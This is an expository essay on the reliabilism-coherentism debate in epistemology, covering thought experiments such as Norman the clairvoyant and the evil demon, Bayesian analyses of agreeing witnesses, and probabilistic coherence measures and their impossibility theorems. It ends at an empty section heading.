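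Goldman had already dealt with cases like the first three. In his 1979 paper, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that almost all of these memories are mistaken. Jones goes on believing his memories. To make such beliefs unjustified, Goldman added the condition that the person must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones had such a process, since he could have considered what his parents' testimony implied. Samantha, Casper and Maud could also have used their evidence, but Norman has none.

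BonJour objected that this condition excludes good beliefs. A historian, Cecil, reaches a correct answer by sound methods. He also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions but would have been wrong about this one. Consulting the ball is a reliable process that would have changed his mind, so the condition seems to make his belief unjustified. Goldman's paper contains a reply. He meant the condition to cover processes such as recalling and weighing evidence one already has, and did not require people to gather more.

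A more direct defence of reliabilism is that BonJour asks too much of Norman. Hauptli cites the philosopher Robert Fogelin's point that people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. They rely on proprioception, the sense of the body's position, which most people have never heard of or reflected on. BonJour's own textbook describes a similar objection about his dog Emma, who seemed to know when a squirrel was nearby but surely had no opinion about the reliability of her eyes. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* argues that BonJour's cases rely on a "highly questionable" idea of epistemic responsibility.

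The comparison with proprioception is not quite fair to BonJour, though. People find their legs where they expected them many times a day, so their beliefs about their posture fit with what they see and touch, even if they have no name for the sense. Norman, by contrast, has had only one thought and hasn't checked it against anything.

Other reliabilists distrust the reactions that the stories produce. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, notes that most adults are sceptical about clairvoyance, and that readers meet Norman after three people who ignore evidence. He tells Norman's story first, replaces clairvoyance with "process P", and thinks it is then no longer obvious that Norman lacks knowledge. *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* looks at real people who acquired a new sense. They had to adapt through a long and difficult process that changed their brains and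 skills, so Truetemp would need far more than a device under his scalp. According to the paper, readers who learn this no longer think his beliefs are unjustified.

Experiments support some of this distrust. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had first read a clear case of knowledge than if they read his case first. But experiments do not favour reliabilism either. Turri, in *A New Paradigm for Epistemology*, ran nine studies with 1,262 participants and argued that ordinary judgements about knowledge do not follow reliability, because people readily credit others with knowledge that comes from an unreliable ability. Both papers concern judgements about knowledge, and people may judge justification differently.

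Recent defenders have changed the theory itself. Some require a process to have the right kind of origin, such as learning or evolution, which would exclude a secret implant. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* defends virtue epistemology, which evaluates a belief by the abilities of the person who holds it. On such a view, the surgeon's device gets the credit for the accuracy of Truetemp's beliefs. These defenders accept that Truetemp's belief is defective but do not attribute the defect to a lack of coherence.

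### The thinker deceived by a demon

The second thought experiment removes reliability and leaves coherence in place. Imagine someone who has had exactly your experiences, memories and beliefs since birth and who reasons exactly as you do, but whose experiences all come from a demon bent on deception. Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used this case against reliabilism in 1983, and Cohen developed it in 1984. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps:

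1. The deceived thinker's beliefs are no less justified than yours.
2. The processes that produce them are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Norman's case was meant to show that reliability is not sufficient for justification, and this one that it is not necessary. Cohen's reason for the first step was that a person who believes what the evidence supports "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, generalize the verdict to the principle that any two people who are exactly alike mentally are alike in what they are justified in believing. If so, a source's actual reliability can affect justification only if it also makes a difference in the person's mind.

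Some reliabilists reject the first step. They compare the deceived thinker to a driver who breaks a rule because somebody has hidden the road sign. The driver has an excuse but has still broken the rule, and the thinker may likewise have an excellent excuse for beliefs that are not justified. This reply separates being reasonable from being justified, which many philosophers find hard to accept because the thinker has reasoned as carefully as anyone could.

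In 1986 Goldman tried a compromise in which a process counts as reliable if it would be reliable in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so the deceived thinker's beliefs are justified after all. Critics replied that clairvoyance could then never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight does here.

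### Beliefs that cohere but miss the world

The deceived thinker is also a problem for coherentists. They can explain why the thinker seems reasonable, but the thinker's beliefs cohere as well as yours even though most of those about the world are false. BonJour's textbook calls this the input or isolation problem. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be coherent without any influence from the world they describe.

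The alternative-systems objection goes further, holding that coherence alone gives no reason to choose between two coherent accounts that contradict each other. Somebody could invent two detailed accounts of last night, one with heavy rain and one with a clear sky, each with a matching rain gauge reading and matching memories from the neighbours. Both accounts would be coherent, but they can't both be true.

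BonJour's 1985 answer relied on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which arise without inference, as beliefs from sight and memory usually do. Suppose a person looks out of the window and comes to believe there is a crow outside. Her justification is that this belief arose spontaneously through looking and that beliefs arising this way are mostly true, so there is probably a crow outside. Her other beliefs support this generalization, since many earlier beliefs of the same kind turned out to be true. She therefore needs no foundation outside her beliefs, yet the world still influences what she believes, and a surprising sight can disrupt her whole system of beliefs.

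BonJour then added the Observation Requirement, under which a justified system must contain such beliefs and treat a reasonable variety of them as reliable. An invented account would probably not stay coherent for long while spontaneous beliefs kept coming in. If a system does stay coherent and stable, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches reality.

In *BonJourian Coherentism*, from his Gifford Lectures, Alvin Plantinga asks why the truth of a set of beliefs would explain their coherence better than a demon who keeps them coherent. BonJour's answer is that an elaborate demon is less probable before any evidence comes in. Much of his argument therefore depends on a judgement of probability that doesn't come from coherence.

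BonJour later gave up coherentism, largely because of a flaw in his account of observation. In a coherentist theory, only another belief can show that a belief came from observation. An invented system can include the beliefs that its members came from observation and that such observations are reliable. It would then pass every test a coherentist can apply, with no input from the world. BonJour now thinks that people are directly aware of their own experiences and can compare a description of an experience with the experience itself, so the chain of reasons ends with experience.

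The same objection applies to the belief graph. Somebody enters its credibility scores, so an invented source with a score of 0.9 looks the same in the graph as a real source whose reliability justifies that score.

### Actual reliability and stored credibility

The objection depends on the difference between reliability, which Goldman's theory is about, and credibility, which is all that a person or a database can store. The cases differ as follows:

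| Person | Actual reliability of the process | Credibility the person gives it | Fit with other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | High | High | High |
| Norman or Truetemp | High | No estimate | None |
| Thinker deceived by a demon | Very low | High | High |

The first and last rows differ only in the second column, and neither the observer nor the deceived thinker can tell what that column records. Storing credibility and fit separately would help Norman by showing that his belief has no assessed source and no support, but it would not help the deceived thinker.

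Goldman came close to this distinction in 1979. He imagined a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He thought people would still call beliefs based on it unjustified because they believe it is unreliable, so his explanation of their judgements had to refer to their beliefs about reliability. That explains how people use the word "justified", but makes the theory depend on credibility. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* discusses BonJour's 2003 objection that reliabilism gives a believer only a conditional reason: if the process is reliable, the belief is probably true. To conclude that the belief is probably true, the believer also needs some evidence that the process is reliable.

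Fit can provide this evidence. Suppose Norman records his thoughts about the President in a diary and checks each one in the newspaper. If a clairvoyant is always right and a guesser is right 5% of the time, each success multiplies the odds that Norman is clairvoyant by 1/0.05 = 20. The probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.89 after three successes and about 0.99 after four. The agreement between his thoughts and the newspaper has made a previously unassessed source highly credible, so his next thought about the President should carry great weight even if nothing else supports it.

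Credibility and fit still need separate records after this, because the four successes have already raised the source's credibility. If Norman also counted them directly in favour of his next thought, he would count them twice.

The same calculation fails for the deceived thinker. If the demon supplies both the thoughts and the newspapers, four successes are equally likely whether or not the thoughts are true. The thinker assumes the newspaper is an independent check, so would multiply by 20 each time and become confident in a worthless source. So fit is evidence of reliability only if the beliefs that provide it don't share the source's errors.

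### Four views that keep both

Goldman's *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988) distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if a reliable process produced it. It is weakly justified if an unreliable process produced it but the person is blameless for holding it. The deceived thinker's beliefs are therefore weakly justified, while yours can be strongly justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour objects that the deceived thinker seems at least as justified as you are, yet Goldman gives the two of you different kinds of justification.

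One repair is to call every blameless belief weakly justified, whatever produced it, so that both you and the deceived thinker have weakly justified beliefs. But then a victim of brainwashing may have them too, and the deceived thinker, who reasons carefully from experience, seems better justified than the victim.

Sosa found a stranger consequence of Goldman's conditions. Suppose a man thinks one of his beliefs came from reading tea leaves, a method he considers worthless. In fact it came from an equally worthless method that he has never thought about and cannot assess. These conditions count the belief as weakly justified. Sosa objected that it is extremely strained to call this man blameless, since he holds a belief he himself traces to a bad source.

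Goldman's division gives a belief one of two labels, never both. It also doesn't measure coherence, because blamelessness depends mainly on what the person could have known about the process that produced the belief. The division separates reliability from something like credibility, so it gives little support to scoring a belief's source and coherence separately.

Ernest Sosa's own view comes closer. He distinguishes between beliefs produced by an ability that is reliable in the person's actual surroundings and beliefs produced by an ability that would be reliable in less hostile surroundings. The deceived thinker's beliefs are only of the second kind. In 1985 Sosa regarded the justification of such beliefs as largely a matter of coherence. Goldman objected that ordinary people do not evaluate beliefs against two different environments.

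Sosa also separates animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge requires a true belief that comes from a reliable ability, so Emma can know that there is a squirrel nearby. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of how one formed the belief and why that method is trustworthy. Norman might have animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. Both are real attributes, but they overlap, because the coherence Sosa requires includes beliefs about the reliability of one's own abilities. A high score for reflection would therefore already include an estimate of the source's credibility.

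William Alston's *Beyond "Justification"* (2005) gives the strongest support for separate attributes. Alston argued that philosophers had been using "justified" for many different good features of beliefs, and that there was no single property for their theories to be right or wrong about. He proposed giving up the word and studying the features individually, including having adequate grounds, coming from a reliable process, and being held responsibly. He treated coherence as a good feature of whole systems. On this view, Norman's belief has some of these features and lacks others, and there is no further question of whether it is justified. But Alston lists many more than two features, and because he assigns coherence to systems, his account doesn't measure how well a single belief fits.

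Susan Haack's *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) combines the two kinds of support in a single judgement, an approach she calls foundherentism. Her model is a crossword puzzle, in which the clues correspond to experience and the completed entries to a person's other beliefs. A solver's confidence in an entry should depend on how well it fits the clue and the crossing entries, how secure those crossing entries are, and how much of the puzzle is complete. The clues are not quite sources in the sense used here, because Haack's account concerns the evidence a person has, not the reliability of a process.

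Haack's view supports the idea of a single attribute with two kinds of evidence for it, but crossword solvers still have to keep the two kinds apart. She requires crossing entries to be secure independently of the entry they support. If a solver wrote in 4 across only because it fitted 2 down, 4 across gives no further support to 2 down.

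## Two witnesses who agree

Norman's diary and Haack's crossword both rely on agreement between things that could have disagreed. The simplest case is two witnesses who tell the same story. In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who do this without having influenced one another. One report alone might do little to support the story, which might be improbable to begin with. Lewis held that the witnesses' agreement could still make it highly probable, because a false witness has a huge number of stories to choose from. He compared false witnesses agreeing by chance to drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

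According to Lewis, agreement between witnesses helps only if each report has some credibility of its own, however small. BonJour denied this in 1985. In his view, enough independent agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the witnesses are known liars. His coherentism depended on this claim.

Probability theory can settle the dispute, but only once "independent" and "no credibility" have exact meanings.

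### Independent witnesses

Two reports are conditionally independent if, given whether the claim is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose two neighbours each say "closed" 80% of the time when the bridge is closed and 20% of the time when it is open, and the traveller starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is closed. The chance that the second neighbour will say "closed" is initially 0.5. After the first says it, the traveller's credence rises to 0.8, so the chance that the second will say it rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The reports are therefore correlated. But someone who knew that the bridge was closed would put the chance at 0.8 whether or not the first neighbour had spoken.

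Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, defends conditional independence as the right condition for witnesses and distinguishes it from independence between the claims themselves. For example, "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal" support each other, but two witnesses who have never met can each report one of them. If independent witnesses had to report unrelated claims, they could never agree.

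Two conditionally independent reports of "closed" raise the credence to 0.94, but it stays at 0.8 if the second neighbour only repeats the first. If the second neighbour copies the first neighbour half of the time and otherwise reports independently, the credence falls in between. Once the first has said "closed", the second says it with probability 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.6 if it is open. This likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the credence from 0.8 to 0.86.

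### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let A be the claim, and let E1 and E2 be the two witnesses' reports of it. P(E1 | A) means the probability of the first report if A is true. Suppose that each report alone leaves the probability of A unchanged. By Bayes' rule, each must then have a likelihood ratio of 1:

P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not A)

P(E2 | A) = P(E2 | not A)

Conditional independence allows us to multiply the probabilities of the two reports:

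P(E1 and E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A) = P(E1 | not A) × P(E2 | not A) = P(E1 and E2 | not A)

So the two reports together also have a likelihood ratio of 1, and they do not change the probability of A. The same argument works for any number of witnesses. The philosopher Michael Huemer published this result in 1997 for two witnesses who make the same claim, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different claims that support each other.

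The result favours Lewis. Reports with very little credibility can together make a story probable. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the story has a prior probability of 0.1, five agreeing reports raise that probability to 0.78 and ten raise it to 0.99. Reports with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 never raise it.

Lewis's definition of independence would have made BonJour right that agreement can support a claim even when each report alone does not. Lewis required the reports to be independent only given that the claim is false. Suppose that when the bridge is open, each neighbour says "closed" half the time, independently of the other. When it is closed, each still says so half the time, but they always say the same thing. Each report alone is no evidence either way. Two reports of "closed" have a probability of 0.5 if the bridge is closed and 0.25 if it is open, so together they raise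 the credence that it is closed from 0.5 to 0.67. But these neighbours are not independent in the ordinary sense, because something makes their reports match whenever the bridge is closed. Olsson therefore considers Lewis's definition too weak.

### What "no credibility" means

The proof assumes that a report without credibility does not change the probability of its content. Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that BonJour instead meant that a report has no credibility if it is as likely to be false as true, and negative credibility if it is more likely to be false.

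Roche's example has ten equally likely suspects, including Smith, and witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. A liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness names Smith with probability 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.5 × 1/9 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 9. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, so the report has no credibility in BonJour's sense but a good deal in Lewis's. A second report raises it to 0.9 and a third to 0.99.

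The same calculation supports BonJour's remark about liars, up to a point:

| Share of witnesses who are liars | Likelihood ratio of one report | Smith's guilt after one report | After five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.9998 |
| 8 in 10 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When eight in ten witnesses are liars, a single report is probably false, but five matching reports make a strong case. When nine in ten are liars, even twenty matching reports are no evidence that the man they name is guilty. Twenty liars would be very unlikely to name the same innocent man, but it is equally unlikely that all twenty witnesses are truth-tellers.

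Olsson objected that anyone who gives truth-telling and lying equal chances has already given each report some credibility in Lewis's sense, which BonJour's theory was supposed to do without. Roche answers that coherentists only deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can accept that an unjustified belief is a sign of the truth, as Norman's is to anyone who knows about his power. This is a good defence of coherentism, but it concedes Lewis's point about probability, since the witnesses' agreement now makes what they say more probable only because each report is already some evidence for it.

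Huemer later decided that his 1997 refutation of coherentism was mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2011 paper replaced both premises. The new independence condition is that, given the first witness's report, the second witness is more likely to make the same report if the claim is true than if it is false. The new "no credibility" condition is that the first report leaves the claim's probability unchanged if the second witness does not make the same report. According to the encyclopedia, a critic could call this defence of coherentism weak, because nobody has shown that agreement must raise the probability under these conditions.

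Huemer's new conditions bring back the individual credibility that BonJour wanted to do without. Let k be the probability that only the first witness reports the claim. Huemer's second condition makes k the same whether the claim is true or false. Let s be the probability that both witnesses report it if it is true, and t the probability that both report it if it is false. His first condition is then s/(s + k) > t/(t + k), which holds only if s is greater than t. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio above 1. But the first report alone has a likelihood ratio of (s + k)/(t + k), which is also above 1. The two neighbours at the bridge satisfy these conditions. If one says "closed" and the other says "open", the traveller's probability that the bridge is closed returns to 0.5, yet each neighbour alone is a good source.

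In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but questions what it implies about the order of events. He thinks agreement can make previously irrelevant reports relevant. He once saw an odd shadow in his young son's room at night and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", apparently in play. Some days after that, his daughter said it too. Poston realized that all three events might be evidence, searched the room and found a snake.

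Poston compares this to taking a coin from a jar and assuming it is fair. If 723 of 1,000 flips land heads, one should drop the assumption, although no single flip seemed to be evidence against it. He models the assumption as a credence of 1, which ordinary conditionalization can never lower, so he proposes a different rule for such cases.

A less drastic explanation is that the initial credence that the coin was fair was slightly below 1. Suppose the coin's owner gives a one-in-a-billion probability to the coin having a 72.3% bias towards heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. The first head changes that probability by less than a billionth, which is too little to notice. The whole run of flips favours the bias by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 44, which is far more than enough to outweigh its low starting probability. Poston is right that people may be unmoved by single reports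 and then rightly moved by several, but Lewis's view also predicts this for reports with very low credibility.

### Explanatory coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard models agreement without probability, treating coherence as the problem of which claims to accept and which to reject. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. Contradictory claims conflict. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. Thagard's program ECHO searches for the division into accepted and rejected claims that fits as many of these links as possible.

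Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, applies a simplified version of ECHO to witnesses. A division of claims into accepted and rejected scores a point when it accepts both claims in a coherent pair, or exactly one claim in a conflicting pair. With a single witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well, and each scores 2. With two witnesses, Poston adds the observations that their reports match and that nobody has seen them in contact. The hypothesis that the witnesses are truthful and independent explains all of this and scores 12. Poston concludes that ECHO captures BonJour's intuition, because one report leaves the two explanations tied, while two matching reports lead it to accept that the witnesses are truthful.

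The margin is only one point, though, because the account in which the witnesses are misleading and have colluded scores 11. The extra point comes from the observation that nobody saw them in contact, which only the independence hypothesis explains. Without that observation, the two accounts tie at 11. Adding more witnesses in the same way raises both scores equally, so the margin would still be one point with a hundred agreeing witnesses. But Lewis and BonJour both thought that more agreement should count for more.

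With a single witness, truth and falsehood tie, which is closer to Roche's credence of 0.5 than to a report that changes nothing. For a claim that began at 0.1, a credence of 0.5 would be a large rise. Poston's version gives the claim no starting probability, so it can't distinguish a tie from a report that changes nothing.

### Three factors in one formula

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives a formula for how strongly to believe a set of reports taken together. It assumes n conditionally independent, equally reliable sources, each reporting one claim. A source affirms its claim with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false, and x is q divided by p, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A neighbour who affirms true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time has an x of 0.25.

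Let a0 be the probability, before any reports, that all the claims are true. Let a1 be the probability that exactly one is false, a2 that exactly two are false, and so on. After all the reports, the probability that every claim is true is

P* = a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ)

One source affirms each claim, and a source is x times as likely to affirm a false claim as a true one. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of a combination by x for each false claim in it.

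Bovens and Hartmann read three factors from this formula. The first term, a0, is how expected the information was. They measure reliability as 1 − x, which is 0 for sources that guess and 1 for sources that are always right. The person using the formula has to estimate x, so this measure expresses credibility in the sense used here. The remaining a-values show how the claims overlap, which bears on their coherence.

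Their example is a search for a corpse in Tokyo. A map of the city has 100 squares, and each is equally likely to contain the corpse. In the base case, one source reports that it is in squares 41 to 60 and the other that it is in squares 51 to 70. Both are right about 10 squares, exactly one is right about 20, and neither is right about 70. With x = 0.25,

P* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.0625) = 0.516

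In case A, the sources report squares 50 to 60 and squares 51 to 61. They still share the same 10 squares, but now only two squares appear in just one report. P* rises to 0.625. The quality of the sources and the prior probability of the shared area are unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from the better fit between the reports.

To isolate coherence, Bovens and Hartmann divide P* by the value it would have if both sources had reported exactly the shared area. That value is 0.64 in the base case, so the coherence measure is 0.516/0.64 = 0.806. In case A, the coherence measure is 0.977.

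Case B is harder to judge. The sources report squares 26 to 60 and squares 41 to 75. They share 20 squares, a larger proportion of what each reported, but their reports are also vaguer. The coherence measure depends on how good the sources are:

| | Coherence at x = 0.25 | Coherence at x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.806 | 0.942 |
| Case B | 0.816 | 0.920 |

Case B is more coherent than the base case when the sources are good and less coherent when they are poor. The order changes at an x of about 0.30, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Case A is more coherent than the base case at every x between 0 and 1.

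Case B has a higher final probability P* than the base case both at x = 0.25 (0.653 against 0.516) and at x = 0.75 (0.283 against 0.155), mainly because its shared area was twice as probable from the start. The order changes only for the part of P* that Bovens and Hartmann attribute to coherence. They conclude that coherence can rank only some sets, and that there is no answer to whether case B is more coherent than the base case.

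### Measuring coherence from the claims alone

Other philosophers wanted a measure that ignores the sources. Olsson and David Glass independently proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. The result measures how much the claims overlap, from 0 to 1. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which is what it would equal if the claims were unrelated. A result above 1 means the claims are more likely to be true together than they would be if unrelated.

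The two measures disagree about Tokyo:

| | Olsson and Glass | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Case A | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| Case B | 0.40 | 1.6 |

Both measures rank case A highest, but Olsson and Glass's ranks case B above the base case and Shogenji's ranks it below. Olsson suggests that his measure shows how much claims agree, while Shogenji's shows how striking the agreement is. Two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" agree as completely as two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", but the first pair's agreement is more striking.

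The overlap measure has a serious flaw, because adding a claim can never increase it. A new claim can't raise the probability that all the claims are true, and it can't lower the probability that at least one is. But some new claims should increase coherence. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit poorly together, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" should make them fit better.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a measure that avoids this flaw. They divide Olsson and Glass's overlap by the overlap that unrelated claims with the same probabilities would have. In their example, two witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both attended a party. In one situation, Mr A is 90% likely to attend, and Ms B is 60% likely to attend if he does and 90% likely if he does not. In the other, he is 10% likely to attend, and she is 50% likely if he does and 10% likely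 if he does not. The reports fit together better in the second situation, where his presence makes hers more likely. The plain overlap is nevertheless higher in the first, 0.55 against 0.26, because both people are likely to attend anyway. The new measure is 0.93 in the first situation and 4.2 in the second.

Their measure also needs little calculation. An earlier attempt to repair the overlap measure required comparing every pair of non-overlapping groups of claims, which means more than 1.7 billion comparisons for 20 claims.

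### The impossibility theorems

Philosophers hoped that a set of claims that scored higher on these measures would be more likely to be true, other things being equal. They call such a measure truth conducive. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence cannot be truth conducive, because adding a claim often makes a set more coherent but never makes it more probable that every member is true. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that what matters is how probable the claims are once the reports have come in.

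The Tweety example shows the difference. Suppose that half the animals in some group are birds, half live on the ground and only 1% are both, all of them penguins. Three sources, each with an x of 0.25, report in turn that Tweety, one of these animals, is a bird, lives on the ground and is a penguin. After the first two reports, the probability that both claims are true is 0.04. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 0.14, so the larger set of claims is more probable than the smaller one.

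In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims is truth conducive, meaning that a more coherent set is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the claims are reported by independent sources that are equally reliable and better than guessing. Their proof compares two sets of three claims that are equally probable before the reports. Which set is more probable afterwards depends on how reliable the sources are.

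Two more maps of 100 squares show how this can happen. On each, three witnesses report areas that share only squares 1 to 10.

- Close map: two witnesses report squares 1 to 20, and the third reports squares 1 to 10 and 21 to 30.
- Scattered map: each witness reports squares 1 to 10 and another 20 squares that nobody else reports.

| Likelihood ratio of each report | Close map | Scattered map |
|---|---|---|
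| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The figures are the probabilities that the corpse is in the shared area. On the close map, the corpse could be in squares 11 to 20 if only the third witness is wrong. On the scattered map, it can be outside the shared area only if at least two witnesses are wrong. Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so with them the probability is higher on the scattered map. With poor witnesses it is higher on the close map, because two mistakes are common and the scattered map has many more squares where exactly two witnesses would be wrong.

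A coherence measure that depends only on the claims must rank one map above the other or rank them equally. If it ranks the close map higher, a likelihood ratio of 10 refutes it, and if it ranks the scattered map higher, a ratio of 2 refutes it. If it ranks them equally, either ratio refutes it, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable. Olsson and Glass's measure, Shogenji's, and Hartmann and Trpin's all rank the close map higher, so a likelihood ratio of 10 is a counterexample to each.

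Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005 with just two witnesses who say the same thing. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, set out its conditions. Each witness is either completely reliable or picks at random, and neither knows the other's story. Let h be the probability that the story is true before any reports, and r the probability that a given witness is reliable. A witness who guesses tells the story with probability h, like someone who picks a face at random from a line-up. After both reports, the probability that the story is true is

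(r + (1 − r)h)² / (r² + (1 − r²)h)

Compare a line-up of ten suspects, where h is 0.1, with a line-up of two, where h is 0.5:

| | Guilt if r = 0.5 | Guilt if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten suspects | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Two suspects | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In a line-up of ten, the suspect starts with a lower probability of guilt than in the small line-up, but two guessers are less likely to pick the same person. The second effect is larger only when the witnesses are probably reliable. Shogenji's measure is 10 for the large line-up and 2 for the small one however reliable the witnesses are, so it gives the wrong order when r is 0.1. By Olsson's theorem, every measure that distinguishes such cases gives the wrong order for some value of r.

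Critics have attacked the "other things being equal" clause. Olsson lets the starting probability of the story vary, and several philosophers think a fair comparison should hold more fixed. Olsson replies that we can hold a factor fixed only if it can vary separately from coherence, and that the starting probability can't. Bovens and Hartmann's theorem is less open to the critics' objection because it holds the starting probability of the whole set fixed. Huemer again rejects conditional independence as a premise, and he doubts that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that saving coherence by adding conditions could make it a guide to truth merely by definition.

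The theorems allow source credibility and coherence to be stored as separate attributes. Olsson calls coherence "horizontal", because it relates claims to one another, and reliability "vertical", because it relates a claim to its report. The witnesses on the two maps could be reliable or unreliable without any change in what they say. But the effect of coherence on belief depends on the sources. Coherence adds nothing if the sources only guess, or if they are never wrong, since their reports are then already certain. Between those extremes, the reliability of the sources can determine which of two sets of claims is better supported. A program will therefore order some sets wrongly if it computes a fit score from the claims alone and then combines it with a source score by a rule under which more fit always means more belief.

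The formula for P* avoids this because it uses the full list of a-values instead of a single coherence score. The list is short, with four numbers for three claims, but calculating the list is harder because it requires the probability of every combination of true and false claims.

### How often coherence points the right way

A coherence measure that sometimes ranks sets of claims in the wrong order may still be useful. Staffan Angere ran large computer simulations in 2007 and 2008 and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, though how often depended on the measure. Coherence is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for judging which claims are more probable when checking them directly takes a lot of work.

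Hartmann and Trpin go further and propose judging coherence measures by how well they indicate truth. People have no clear intuitions about the coherence of large sets, and the abstract principles proposed for measures rarely apply to large sets. One such principle requires a measure to rate sets of positively related claims above a fixed threshold and sets of negatively related claims below it. When Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random sets of three claims, the principle applied to only 2,400, and it applied to no sets of six claims. In their comparison, the new measure indicated truth better than its rivals.

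Results like these depend on which cases a simulation generates. A measure that is right in most random cases could still be wrong in most of the cases that matter to a particular user, especially if the sources share a bias. Angere's result is compatible with the theorems, which require only one case where a measure fails.

### Agreement as evidence about the witnesses

Olsson and Stefan Schubert argued in 2007 that coherence may be a better sign of reliable sources than of true claims. The line-ups show why. One report leaves the probability that the witness is reliable unchanged, because a guesser is as likely as a reliable witness to name a given suspect. When two witnesses agree, it rises:

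| | Reliability if r = 0.5 | Reliability if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten suspects | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Two suspects | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Agreement on one suspect out of ten is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than agreement on one out of two. Unlike the order for guilt, which reversed, this order is the same whether the witnesses began with good or poor credibility.

According to the summary of Schubert's 2011 thesis, *Coherence and Reliability*, Shogenji's measure was the only one that tracked reliability in all the special cases he examined, but no measure does so in the most general case. His proof compares three unrelated reports with three that support each other in pairs but can't all be true. In the Tokyo example, the second set could be reports of squares 1 to 20, squares 11 to 30, and squares 1 to 10 together with 21 to 30. Any two of these areas share ten squares, but no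 square is in all three.

Unrelated reports do not change the credibility of the witnesses. The effect of the inconsistent reports depends on how credible the witnesses were to begin with. If each witness has a 0.9 chance of being reliable after giving their own report, the chance falls to 0.65 once all three have spoken, because at least one of them must be wrong. If the chance was 0.1, it rises to 0.12, because it is now more likely that two of them are right. Any measure that ranks one set of reports above the other will therefore be wrong for some starting credibility.

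Schubert and Olsson prove a link between coherence and reliability for witnesses who are either all reliable or all unreliable, which also covers a single source that makes several claims. In the simplest version, a reliable source affirms a claim exactly when it is true, and an unreliable one affirms each claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability. The likelihood ratio in favour of the source being reliable then equals Shogenji's coherence measure for its claims. If one informant had given both reports in the Tokyo base case, the odds of reliability would rise by a factor of 2.5, which would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.71. In case A the odds would rise by a factor of 8.3, which would raise the probability to 0.89.

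The result depends on the assumption that an unreliable source makes each claim separately. Lewis had already said that a story made up "the way a novelist writes a novel" gives no evidence of fact, however well its parts agree. A liar who prepares a story makes its parts fit, and so is much more likely to make coherent claims than a source that guesses. The likelihood ratio would then be well below 8.3, and it would fall below 1 if liars told more coherent stories than honest informants do.

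## How people weigh a source against what it says

In the line-ups, a single report left the witness's credibility unchanged. In everyday life, though, when a stranger says that the Earth is flat, listeners reject the claim and also think less of the stranger. The earlier calculation for the neighbour at the bridge could not capture this effect because it fixed the neighbour's reliability in advance. A model with learned reliability starts with an estimate of the source's reliability and revises it based on what the source says.

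### One report, two results

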